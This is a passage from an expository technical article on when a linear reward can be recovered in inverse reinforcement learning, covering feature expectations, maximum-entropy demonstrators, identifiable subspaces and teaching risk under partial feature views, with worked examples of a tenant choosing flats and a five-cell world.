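# Recovering a linear reward from partly observed features: identifiability limits in inverse reinforcement learning

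## What demonstrations reveal about a reward when every feature is visible

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number for each situation, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and infers a reward that represents what they want. This matters in robotics, where a good driver can demonstrate driving but cannot write down how she trades speed against safety. It also matters in economics, where researchers have separately developed similar formulas for estimating preferences from choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys that work.

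The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour is observed, and the learner is the system that infers the reward from that behaviour. Most methods give the learner a list of features, which are numbers that describe each state of the world, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so the learner only has to find the weights. In practice, a learner may see only some of the features, or only combinations of them. To judge how much this limits what the learner can recover, we need to know how much it can recover when it sees every feature.

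### Policies, features and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. A discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of gamma^t, so later rewards count for less. With gamma = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.35.

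Each state s has k features, written phi(s), and the reward is R(s) = w · phi(s), the sum of each feature times its weight. For highway driving, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The value of a policy pi is the discounted reward it collects on average, and linearity lets the weights come out of the average:

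value(pi) = E[R(s_0) + gamma R(s_1) + gamma² R(s_2) + …]

= E[w · phi(s_0) + gamma w · phi(s_1) + gamma² w · phi(s_2) + …]

= w · E[phi(s_0) + gamma phi(s_1) + gamma² phi(s_2) + …]

= w · mu(pi)

The vector mu(pi) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature that the policy encounters. It does not depend on w. The value of a policy depends on the policy only through these k numbers, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every reward that is linear in the features.

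The rest of the argument uses an invented example in which a tenant chooses once among three flats and then stays for good. Each flat has two features, quietness and nearness to work. The choice takes one step, in which both features are zero. The discount factor gamma is 0.9, so the discounted total of each feature over an endless stay is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times its value per step.

| Flat | Features | mu | Value if w = (0.6, 0.8) | Value if w = (0.8, 0.6) |
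|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | (1, 0) | (9, 0) | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Central | (0, 1) | (0, 9) | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Compromise | (0.8, 0.8) | (7.2, 7.2) | 10.08 | 10.08 |

### Why the weights stay ambiguous

Suppose the tenant's true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and she always chooses the highest-scoring flat under these weights. The learner can observe her choosing the compromise flat any number of times. What can it infer about w from these choices?

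To begin with, demonstrations reveal very little about the reward. The weight vector (0, 0) makes all flats equally good, so it is consistent with the tenant's choice and with any other. Multiplying w by a positive number scales all values equally and changes no choice. The common remedy for both problems is to fix the length of w at 1, but this convention adds no knowledge about the tenant.

Many weight vectors remain even among those of length 1. The compromise flat beats the quiet one when 7.2 w1 + 7.2 w2 ≥ 9 w1, or w2 ≥ w1/4, and it beats the central flat when w1 ≥ w2/4. Any tenant who gives one feature between a quarter and four times the weight of the other will therefore choose the compromise flat. These weights form a cone, which in two dimensions is a wedge with its tip at the origin, and it is about 62 degrees wide. In general, each rival policy pi contributes one inequality, w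 · (mu(demonstrator) − mu(pi)) ≥ 0, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a cone in k dimensions. More demonstrations of the same optimal policy do not narrow this cone.

Other changes to the reward don't affect the comparison of policies at all. Adding a constant c to the reward of every state adds c/(1 − gamma) to the value of every policy, provided the process never ends early. Potential shaping also preserves the comparison. It uses any function Phi that assigns a number to each state, and adds gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Along any path, the discounted additions sum to −Phi(s_0), because the Phi of each state after the first is added at one step and subtracted at the next. This total depends only on the starting state, not on what the agent does. A constant Phi shifts every reward by the same amount, so adding a constant is a special case of shaping.

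With a linear reward, adding a vector v to w changes the value of each policy pi by v · mu(pi). The change is harmless if this amount is the same for all policies, because the differences in value between them stay the same. This happens when v · (mu(pi) − mu(pi')) = 0 for every pair of policies, which means that v is perpendicular to the attainable differences, the span of all the differences mu(pi) − mu(pi') possible in the given environment. For example, if the tenant's reward included a third feature, rainfall, that was the same in all three flats, its weight could take any value without affecting the tenant's choice.

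### Weights, rankings and performance

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) groups rewards by the data they would produce and, separately, by the result they lead to in an application. The data are sufficient for an application when any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result.

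A learner may have any of three aims, which are easily confused: to recover w itself, to recover the ranking of all policies, or only to perform as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard. A learner that infers weights of (0.8, 0.6) for the tenant whose weights are (0.6, 0.8) still picks the compromise flat, so it performs as well as she does. But it wrongly ranks the quiet flat above the central one. If someone else rents the compromise flat first, the learner picks the quiet flat, worth 5.4 to the tenant, instead of the central one, worth 7.2.

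Because policies can randomise, recovering the ranking means ordering gambles over the three flats as well as the flats themselves. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the tenant is indifferent between the central flat for certain and a gamble that gives the compromise flat with probability 0.38 and the quiet one otherwise. With weights near (0.5, 0.87), the order of the three flats is the same, but the probability that makes her indifferent is 0.62. The complete ranking therefore fixes the ratio of the weights. More generally, it fixes the part of w in the span of the attainable differences, up to a positive factor, but does not constrain the weight on rainfall.

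Performance needs the least. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rests on one inequality. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance epsilon of the demonstrator's. Then for every w of length at most 1,

|w · mu(learner) − w · mu(demonstrator)| ≤ |w| × |mu(learner) − mu(demonstrator)| ≤ epsilon.

The learner doesn't need to know which w is the true one, because the bound holds for all of them. To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary policy. They then repeatedly find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and compute the best policy for those weights. They stop when the margin falls to epsilon.

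In the tenant example, the search starts with the quiet flat. The weights that most favour the demonstrator over that flat are about (−0.24, 0.97), which penalise quietness, and the best flat under them is the central one. The weights that best separate the demonstrator from both the quiet and the central flat are (0.71, 0.71), and the best flat under those is the compromise. Its feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, so the search ends with perfect performance. The final weights are not the tenant's, and nothing in the procedure would have brought them closer.

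Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds of order k/((1 − gamma)² epsilon²), times a logarithm. If the learner has to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from samples, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, then 2k/(epsilon(1 − gamma))² × log(2k/delta) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − delta. For two features, gamma = 0.9, epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.05, this is about 1,750 demonstrations in the worst case, and easy problems should need far fewer.

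The guarantee holds only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, as the example of the vanished compromise flat illustrates. It also assumes that the features are complete. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward contains a remainder that the features do not express, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest value of that remainder. A missing feature with a large weight can make the remainder large, and the bound may then be too loose to be useful.

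### A demonstrator who sometimes errs

Real demonstrators do not always take the best option, and most current methods assume that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly they spread over the actions. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(beta Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking a now and following the same noisy policy afterwards, including the entropy bonuses, and beta sets the precision of the choices. At beta = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as beta grows they approach the optimal policy. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people optimise exactly but respond to private circumstances the observer cannot see, which makes their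 choices look noisy.

With beta = 1, the tenant with weights (0.6, 0.8) takes the compromise flat in about 94 per cent of cases, the central flat in 5 and the quiet flat in 1. The rare choices provide most of the information. The log odds of central against quiet are 1.8, and under the model they equal 9(w2 − w1), so w2 − w1 = 0.2. The log odds of compromise against central are 2.88 = 7.2 w1 − 1.8 w2. These two equations have a single solution, w = (0.6, 0.8), so the cone shrinks to a point. If the learner does not know beta, it recovers only the product of beta and w, which still gives the direction of the weights.

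A fallible demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. For general rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. S'-redistribution cannot occur when reward depends only on the current state. The optimal policy leaves more ambiguity, because it is consistent with every reward that makes the same actions optimal. The maximum-entropy policy narrows the reward further because how often it picks each suboptimal action depends on the reward. A demonstrator who acts optimally except for picking an action uniformly at random one time in twenty reveals no more than the optimal policy does.

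Without features, though, shaping leaves a large ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives in closed form (with beta = 1) all the rewards that explain the behaviour perfectly. Each is the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, plus nu at the current state, minus the discounted expectation of nu at the next state, where nu is any function of time and state that ends at zero. If nu is zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, which, as Rawat and Rust point out, fits any behaviour and is generally not what the person cares about. Counting unknowns also shows the ambiguity, since a world with |S| states and |A| actions has |S| × |A| separate rewards, while the choice probabilities provide only |S| × (|A| − 1) free numbers.

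A linear reward with known features replaces the unknown reward values with k weights, usually far fewer than the choice probabilities can determine. Much of the identification therefore comes from the feature list rather than the demonstrations. An incomplete list weakens the assumption that makes the problem tractable.

### The identifiable subspace

Two papers from 2026 use the curvature of the likelihood, the probability that a given w assigns to the observed behaviour, to study which directions of w noisy choices determine. Both use the Hessian H, the k-by-k matrix of second derivatives of the average negative log-likelihood. For a direction v, v · Hv measures how sharply the fit worsens as w moves along v. If it is zero, the fit does not change, and no amount of data can determine w along v.

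Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the kernel of the Hessian, the set of directions it sends to zero, consists of exactly those changes to w that leave the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories unchanged. They also prove that the kernel is the same at every w, so the learner can work out what it will be unable to learn before it knows anything about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the range of the Hessian, the set of directions perpendicular to its kernel, the identifiable subspace. They trace the unidentifiable directions to potential shaping and to reward changes in states that no policy can reach. When demonstrations come from several environments, the combined identifiable subspace is the sum of the subspaces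 for each environment.

The identifiable subspace equals the span of the attainable differences. The papers do not put it in those words, but a short derivation shows it. If v is perpendicular to all attainable differences, adding it to w shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the noisy optimum does not change and v lies in the kernel of the Hessian. Conversely, if v lies in the kernel, then by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem it acts as potential shaping, apart from changes on events of probability zero, and so adds the same amount to every policy's value. The two sets of invisible directions are therefore the same, and so are their perpendicular complements. (The theorem covers a finite number of steps; discounting can be included by multiplying the features at step t by gamma^t.) For a single choice among options, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise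 takes the distinguishable directions to be the span of the feature differences between options.

For the tenant with two features, the attainable differences span the plane, so both weights are identifiable. At beta = 1, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of mu over her choices, and its curvature is about 2.9 in the steepest direction and 0.35 in the flattest. The learner therefore needs roughly eight times as many demonstrations to estimate the weights as precisely along the flattest direction as along the steepest. Adding rainfall as a third feature gives the Hessian a row and a column of zeros, so no number of demonstrations can identify the rainfall weight.

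All of this assumes that the demonstrator chooses according to the model, which human planners may well not do.

### Seeing features through a matrix

A learner with a partial view observes l numbers about each state instead of the k features, where l is usually smaller than k. When these numbers are weighted sums of the features, the learner observes A phi(s), where A is a view matrix with l rows and k columns. In a subset view, each row of A has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the learner sees l features unchanged and none of the others. In a random mixture view, the entries of A are random, and each observed number combines all the features.

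The kernel of A is the set of feature differences that A maps to zero, so two states whose features differ by a vector in the kernel look identical to the learner. The row space of A is the set of weight vectors that the learner can express. If the learner puts weights u on what it observes, its reward is u · A phi(s), which equals (Aᵀu) · phi(s). The vector Aᵀu is a weighted sum of the rows of A. Every w is the sum of two orthogonal parts, one in the row space and one in the kernel, and the learner cannot express the kernel part.

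When k = 3 and l = 2, the subset view that keeps the first two features has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its kernel is the line through (0, 0, 1), and its row space is the plane of vectors whose third entry is zero. A random mixture view could have the rows (1, 2, −1) and (0, 1, 1), with whole numbers used here for readability. Its kernel is the line through (3, −1, 1), since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and −1 + 1 = 0, and its row space is the plane perpendicular to that line.

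Suppose one demonstrator has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another has weights (0, 0, 1), so the second cares only about the third feature. The subset view preserves all of the first demonstrator's weights and none of the second's. Under the mixture, the component of w in the kernel has length 1/√11, about 0.30, for both demonstrators.

How much such a loss matters depends on both A and the environment, because A determines the kernel and the environment determines the attainable differences. If the kernel is perpendicular to every attainable difference, the hidden part of w does not affect any choice in that environment, and the learner loses nothing by missing it. Otherwise, the demonstrator may be acting on something that the learner cannot represent.

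## A five-cell world in which the learner sees one feature

A car that learns from a human driver relies on cameras and distance sensors, while the driver may pay attention to things the sensors don't measure directly. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) represent what the learner sees of the features with a view matrix A, and scale the reward weights w to length 1. They assume that the learner can find a policy for which A mu(learner) is close to A mu(demonstrator), where mu denotes feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's search finds such a policy, but the analysis holds for any algorithm that does.

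Their example is a row of five cells. The agent starts in each cell with equal probability and moves one cell left or right at every step. At either end it can only move inward. Each cell has its own one-hot feature, which is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, so mu(pi) lists the expected discounted number of visits to each cell. The weights are proportional to (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), so the reward rises steadily from left to right. Dividing them by √2.5 ≈ 1.58 gives w a length of 1. The learner sees only the middle cell's feature, so A is the single row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

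### The best policy and its mirror image

The best policy heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. An agent that starts in cell 1 reaches the middle cell, cell 3, after two steps, and one that starts in cell 2 reaches it after one. An agent that starts in cell 3 is already there, and agents that start in cells 4 and 5 never visit it. With gamma = 0.9, as in the tenant example, the expected discounted number of visits to the middle cell is therefore (0.81 + 0.9 + 1)/5 ≈ 0.54.

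The mirror image of this policy heads left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. It visits the middle cell as often as the original policy does, because the sum is the same with the starting cells in reverse order. The learner cannot tell the two policies apart, although one is worth 3.92 and the other −3.92, the lowest value possible in this world.

Only cells 2, 3 and 4 offer a choice of move, so there are eight deterministic policies, and they form four mirror pairs. The table lists one policy from each pair, with values for w of length 1.

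| Moves from cells 2, 3, 4 | Where the agent ends up | Visits to the middle cell | Value | Value of the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | alternating between 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 3.92 | −3.92 |
| right, right, left | alternating between 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 1.32 | −1.32 |
| left, right, right | on the left from cells 1 and 2, otherwise on the right | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| right, left, right | between 2 and 3 from cells 1 to 3, otherwise on the right | 2.85 | 0.84 | −0.84 |

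Recording more than averages would not help a learner that has only the sensor readings. Under the best policy, a reading of 1 appears at step 0, 1 or 2 with a probability of one fifth each, and with a probability of two fifths it never appears. The mirror image produces exactly the same distribution of sequences, so the readings themselves lack the information needed to tell the two apart.

If the learner also logs the cells and the moves, its data can reveal that it is misspecified. A reward on the middle cell alone is symmetric, so under the maximum-entropy model the demonstrator would leave that cell to the left as often as to the right. The actual demonstrator always leaves to the right, which no weight on the middle cell can explain. But a learner that only matches feature expectations through A never compares the predicted moves with the observed ones.

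### Why a worse demonstration can be safer

A demonstrator who knows what the learner sees may still be unable to control which of the matching policies it picks. If she demonstrates the best policy, the learner may get a value of −3.92. Haug and colleagues suggest that she instead go to the middle and then alternate between cells 3 and 4. This policy has a value of just 1.32, but the only other deterministic policy that matches it is its mirror image, with a value of −1.32. The change raises the worst-case value by 2.6 and lowers the best-case value by the same amount.

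The demonstration in the third row of the table is even safer. The agent never returns to the middle cell after leaving it, and the worst matching policy is worth −0.84, even if the learner randomises. Since 0.20 is the smallest possible number of visits, every matching policy must leave the middle cell for good and can differ only in which side it takes the agent to. The demonstration in the fourth row lacks this protection, because a learner that randomises can reach 2.85 visits by combining the mirror images of the first two policies, and the result is worth −2.46.

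No demonstration can guarantee the learner a positive value, because every policy has a mirror image with the same observed features under A and the opposite value. To do better, the demonstrator has to change which features the learner sees, and Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing which ones to add.

### Teaching risk and the size of the loss

Haug and colleagues measure the mismatch by the teaching risk, rho, which is the largest value of w · v over all vectors v in the kernel of A with length at most 1. The maximum occurs when v points along the projection of w onto the kernel, so rho is the length of that projection. It is also the cosine of the angle between w and the kernel. If w lies in the row space of A, rho is 0.

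For the learner that sees the middle cell, the kernel contains every vector whose third entry is zero. The third entry of w is zero, so w lies in the kernel and rho = 1, its highest possible value.

Theorem 1 turns this number into a bound on performance. Suppose that |A(mu(demonstrator) − mu(learner))| < epsilon. Then

|w · mu(demonstrator) − w · mu(learner)| < epsilon/sigma(A) + rho · diam mu(Pi).

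Here Pi is the set of all policies, and diam mu(Pi) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. Sigma(A) is the smallest length of Av over all unit vectors v perpendicular to the kernel of A.

To prove the theorem, write d for mu(demonstrator) − mu(learner) and split it into a part in the row space and a part in the kernel, d = d_row + d_ker. The two parts contribute separately to the gap:

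1. A maps d_ker to zero, so A d = A d_row. The length of A d_row is at least sigma(A) times the length of d_row, which gives |d_row| < epsilon/sigma(A).
2. Since w has length 1, |w · d_row| ≤ |d_row| < epsilon/sigma(A).
3. Only the kernel part of w affects w · d_ker, and that part has length rho. So |w · d_ker| ≤ rho · |d_ker| ≤ rho · diam mu(Pi).

Adding the bounds in steps 2 and 3 gives the theorem.

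The term epsilon/sigma(A) covers the mismatch that the learner can see. Better matching makes epsilon smaller, and dividing by sigma(A) converts the mismatch from sensor units into feature units. If the learner multiplies all its readings by ten, epsilon and sigma(A) both grow tenfold and the ratio stays the same. But if two rows of A are almost parallel, sigma(A) is small, and a slight mismatch in the readings can correspond to a large difference in the features.

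The term rho · diam mu(Pi) covers the mismatch the learner cannot see. More demonstrations and better matching do not reduce this term, because rho depends on the view and the demonstrator's weights, and the diameter depends on how differently an agent can behave in the environment.

In the five-cell world the diameter is 8.30, which is exactly the distance between the best policy and its mirror image. With a perfect match, epsilon is zero and the bound is 1 × 8.30. The actual gap between those two policies is 3.92 + 3.92, or 7.85 when summed before rounding, so the bound is nearly tight. It is often much looser, as Haug and colleagues found in larger gridworlds with random view matrices.

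### Whether the best policy can look best

A learner that infers a reward, rather than just matching visits, looks for weights under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. In the five-cell example it has a single weight u, on the middle cell. The optimal policies visit that cell as often as possible (4.65 times) if u is positive and as rarely as possible (0.20 times) if u is negative. The policy that is optimal under the true reward visits it 0.54 times, so the learner's reward makes it optimal only if u = 0, when every policy is equally good.

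Haug and colleagues generalise this observation in Proposition 1. If rho > 0, a policy pi* that is optimal for the true reward is suboptimal for every reward the learner can express, except the trivial reward that is zero everywhere. They assume that mu(Pi), the set of attainable feature expectations, is the closure of a bounded open set in k dimensions and has a smooth boundary.

The proof is geometric. The point mu(pi*) lies on the boundary of the set, and w is perpendicular to the boundary there. If rho > 0, the kernel of A contains a vector v with w · v < 0. Because the boundary is smooth, a short step from mu(pi*) along v leads into the interior of the set. Since A v = 0, this step does not change the features the learner sees, so the learner's reward stays the same. From an interior point, a small move in some direction increases that reward. So for any nonzero reward the learner considers,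 some other policy scores higher than pi*.

Theorem 2 limits how suboptimal pi* can look. It guarantees that there are learner weights u of length 1 for which

max over pi of u · A mu(pi) − u · A mu(pi*) ≤ diam mu(Pi) · |A| · rho/√(1 − rho²),

where |A| is the greatest length that A gives to any unit vector. The proof lets the learner use the part of w that it can express, w_row. Since pi* is optimal for w, another policy can beat it under w_row only by as much as it loses under the kernel part, which is at most rho · diam mu(Pi). The length of w_row is √(1 − rho²), and scaling the learner's weights to length 1 multiplies the shortfall by at most |A|/√(1 − rho²).

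For small rho, the best policy is nearly optimal under some reward that the learner can express. As rho approaches 1, the bound goes to infinity, so it gives no information about the learner that sees only the middle cell. The argument for Theorem 2 doesn't use the smooth boundary, but Proposition 1 depends on it.

### A position sensor with high teaching risk and no loss

If the learner's sensor instead reports the agent's position, the view matrix is the single row (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), and the reading in each cell is that cell's number. The learner still receives one number per state.

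The teaching risk hardly improves. The vectors (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) have dot product 5 and lengths √55 and √2.5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 5/√137.5 ≈ 0.43. The part of w in the kernel therefore has length √(1 − 2/11) = √(9/11) ≈ 0.90.

Before scaling, the true reward in every cell is (reading − 3)/2. The learner can reproduce it by putting a positive weight on the reading and subtracting a constant. It can also omit the constant, which shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. A policy that matches the demonstrator's discounted total of readings therefore has the same value as the demonstrator's policy under the true reward.

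The theorems still hold, but their bounds are too loose to be of much use. With a perfect match, Theorem 1 allows a gap of 0.90 × 8.30 ≈ 7.5, while the actual gap is zero. Theorem 2 allows the best policy to fall short by about 130 units of discounted position, although no policy can collect more than 50. The best policy also has the largest total of readings, which Proposition 1 appears to rule out because rho is far above zero.

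The cause is that the agent is in exactly one cell at each step, so its one-hot features always sum to one and the entries of mu(pi) sum to 1/(1 − gamma) = 10 for every policy. The weight vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) therefore gives a constant reward, which never affects a choice. Teaching risk still counts the learner's inability to express this direction as a loss, because it compares w with every vector in the kernel, including feature differences that no pair of policies can produce.

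### The corrected condition

Only attainable differences matter, and this leads to an exact condition for recovery, which the following derivation adds to Haug and colleagues' results. Let D be the span of the attainable differences. The learner's weights u, which amount to weights Aᵀu on the original features, order all policies correctly if

(w − Aᵀu) · d = 0 for every d in D.

The remainder w − Aᵀu must then be orthogonal to D. So the learner can recover the complete ranking if w is the sum of a vector in the row space of A and a vector orthogonal to all attainable differences.

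The condition is also necessary. If w is not such a sum, there is a vector d in both D and the kernel of A with w · d ≠ 0. Because policies can randomise, the set of attainable feature expectations is convex, so some small multiple of d is the difference between the feature expectations of two policies. The learner cannot tell these policies apart, but one has a higher expected reward than the other.

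How the agent can move determines which directions are orthogonal to all attainable differences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the geometry for rewards on state-action pairs. A policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it uses each pair, must satisfy flow equations because the agent can only leave a state it has entered. Potential shaping moves the reward in directions orthogonal to the set of all occupancy measures.

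In the five-cell world, every move leads from an odd-numbered cell to an even-numbered one or back, so the agent can change which odd cells it visits but not how often it is on odd cells. For every policy, the discounted visits to cells 1, 3 and 5 sum to 5.05 and those to cells 2 and 4 sum to 4.95. Two directions, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), are therefore orthogonal to all attainable differences in discounted visits between policies, and their sum is the constant reward.

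This leaves three dimensions in which policies can differ, which matches a count of the choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that occupancy measures lie in a space of at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With two actions, the bound is one dimension per state, and here only cells 2, 3 and 4 offer both actions.

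Because of the alternation, even a learner that sees all five features cannot determine w up to a constant. It can add one number to the odd cells and another to the even cells without changing any prediction. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies when a maximum-entropy demonstrator's behaviour fixes a state-only reward up to a constant. For deterministic moves, its condition requires cycles whose lengths have a greatest common divisor of 1. In the row of cells, every round trip takes an even number of steps, so the condition fails. A test in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) fails for the same reason.

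The corrected condition separates the two sensors. For the position sensor, the unscaled weights are half the row (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) minus 1.5 times the constant vector, so w has the required form. For the middle-cell sensor, the difference between the best policy and its mirror image is about (−4.11, −4.19, 0, 4.19, 4.11). This difference is attainable and lies in the kernel, so the loss of 7.85 is real.

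A subset view can also pass the test. Suppose the learner sees the features of cells 1, 2 and 3 but not those of cells 4 and 5, which hold all the positive reward. The teaching risk is 0.71. But subtracting 1 from the unscaled weights of the odd cells and 0.5 from those of the even cells gives (−2, −1, −1, 0, 0), which needs only the visible features. The learner can represent the demonstrator's preference for the right-hand side as penalties on the left, and it ranks every policy correctly.

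This success depends on the environment. If the agent could also stay where it is, the alternation would end, and only the total number of visits would remain fixed. The learner could no longer tell whether the demonstrator prefers to stay in cell 4 or in cell 5, because both give zeros on all its features, though the position sensor would still work. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, for maximum-entropy demonstrators, a learner can rely on its inferred reward under all small changes to the transition probabilities only if it has identified the reward up to a constant.

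Theorem 1 also improves if the proof uses only vectors in D. Teaching risk then becomes the length of the projection of w onto the intersection of D and the kernel of A, which is 1 for the middle-cell sensor and 0 for the position sensor. Sigma(A) becomes the smallest length of Av over unit vectors v in D that are perpendicular to this intersection. For the position sensor, sigma(A) falls from √55 ≈ 7.42 to √10 ≈ 3.16 because the constant part of the row no longer contributes. The new bound is epsilon/3.16, and it is exact because a mismatch of 1 in the discounted total of positions changes the true value by 0.32.

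The corrected condition determines whether the learner can express a reward that ranks policies correctly, but not whether the data uniquely identify that reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper gives a rank condition under which a reward linear in known features is unique, assuming that the true reward is among the candidates. The middle-cell learner can determine its single weight even though no value of that weight is right.

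### Why Proposition 1 does not apply

The position sensor example does not contradict Proposition 1, because the five-cell world violates both of the proposition's geometric assumptions. The world's feature expectations fill only three of five dimensions, so they contain no open set. Feature expectations also contain no open set in any other problem with one-hot features, including the gridworlds in Haug and colleagues' experiments.

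The set of feature expectations also lacks a smooth boundary. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that in a finite discounted decision process the attainable vectors of expected returns form a closed convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. They assume that the agent may start in any state, which holds here. Feature expectations are such vectors, with each feature treated as one reward, and deterministic policies produce the corners. In the five-cell world the polytope is a distorted cube, whose eight corners are the feature expectations of the eight deterministic policies.

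Corners matter because they can stay optimal when the weights are wrong. At a point on a smooth boundary, only one direction is perpendicular to the surface, so only one weight vector of length 1 makes that point optimal. If the learner cannot express that vector, the optimum moves. A corner is optimal for a cone of weight vectors, and the learner needs to express only one of them.

The tenant's choice among three flats shows this effect without one-hot features. Her feature expectations form a triangle with corners at (9, 0), (0, 9) and (7.2, 7.2), which fills two dimensions. Suppose the learner sees only the sum of quietness and nearness, so A is the row (1, 1). With w = (0.6, 0.8), the teaching risk is 0.14, but the best policy still looks best to the learner because the compromise flat has the highest total, 14.4 against 9 for the others.

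The learner has still lost something, because it cannot distinguish the quiet and central flats, which are worth 5.4 and 7.2 to the tenant. The difference of 1.8 equals the bound in Theorem 1 for a perfect match, 0.14 × 12.7, where 12.7 is the distance between the two corners. The corrected condition detects this loss because attainable differences now span the whole plane, so no direction is orthogonal to all of them, and w does not lie on the line through (1, 1).

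Preserving the best policy therefore requires less of the learner's view than preserving the whole ranking. The learner only needs to be able to express some weight vector inside that policy's cone. So a learner that sees a single positive mixture of quietness and nearness can recognise the compromise flat as the best choice, provided that the mixture gives neither feature more than four times the weight of the other.

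## A hundred features seen through a subset and through random mixtures

We can work out by hand what a view leaves out when there are two or five features, but with a hundred it is more useful to ask how much of w a typical view loses and how much this loss varies between views. Suppose there are k = 100 features and the learner receives l = 50 numbers about each state. In the subset view, these are 50 features picked at random. In the random mixture view, each entry of A is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. No published work seems to compare the two views for inverse reinforcement learning, so we derive the comparison below using published theorems about random projections.

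### Which weights the learner can express

With a subset view, the learner can put a weight on each visible feature but none on a hidden one. It can express w if and only if every feature with a non-zero weight is visible. If only one feature matters, a random half of the features includes it with probability 0.5. If four matter, all four are visible with probability 0.059, and if ten matter, with probability 0.0006.

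With 50 random mixtures of the 100 features, the learner can express only the weight vectors in a random 50-dimensional subspace. The probability that this subspace contains a particular nonzero w is zero, just as a random plane through the origin almost surely misses any given point other than the origin. Even with 99 mixtures, the learner almost surely cannot express w, but with 100 it can almost surely express every weight vector.

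One-hot features relax both conditions slightly. As in the five-cell world, adding the same number to every weight doesn't change any choice, so the learner only has to express w up to an added constant. A subset view then ranks all policies correctly if the hidden features all have the same weight, even if it isn't zero. With random mixtures, 99 are as good as 100.

The subset view does better on this test, because it sometimes succeeds and 50 mixtures never do. But a learner fails the test whether it misses one per cent of w or all of it. The teaching risk rho, the length of the part of w in the kernel of A, measures how much is missing.

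### How the teaching risk varies

For a subset view, rho² is the sum of the squared weights of the hidden features. Each feature is hidden with probability 1 − l/k, and all the squared weights sum to 1, so the mean of rho² is 1 − l/k, or 0.5 here.

The variance follows from the formula for sampling without replacement. The hidden features are a random sample of k − l items from the list w_1², …, w_k², whose average is 1/k. The variance of the sample's total is (k − l)(l/k)S², where

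S² = Σ(w_i² − 1/k)²/(k − 1) = (Σw_i⁴ − 1/k)/(k − 1).

Substituting S² gives

Var(rho²) = (l/k)(1 − l/k)(k Σw_i⁴ − 1)/(k − 1).

The sum Σw_i⁴ measures how concentrated the weights are. It equals 1 when a single feature has all the weight and 1/k when all weights have the same size.

For random mixtures, the kernel of A is a random subspace of k − l dimensions. A normal distribution with independent entries looks the same after any rotation, so only the angle between w and the kernel matters. We can therefore fix the kernel and let w point in a random direction instead. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same exchange to analyse random projections. Let the kernel consist of the first k − l coordinates, and draw the random direction by taking k independent normal numbers g_1, …, g_k and scaling the result to length 1. Then

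rho² = (g_1² + … + g_{k−l}²)/(g_1² + … + g_k²).

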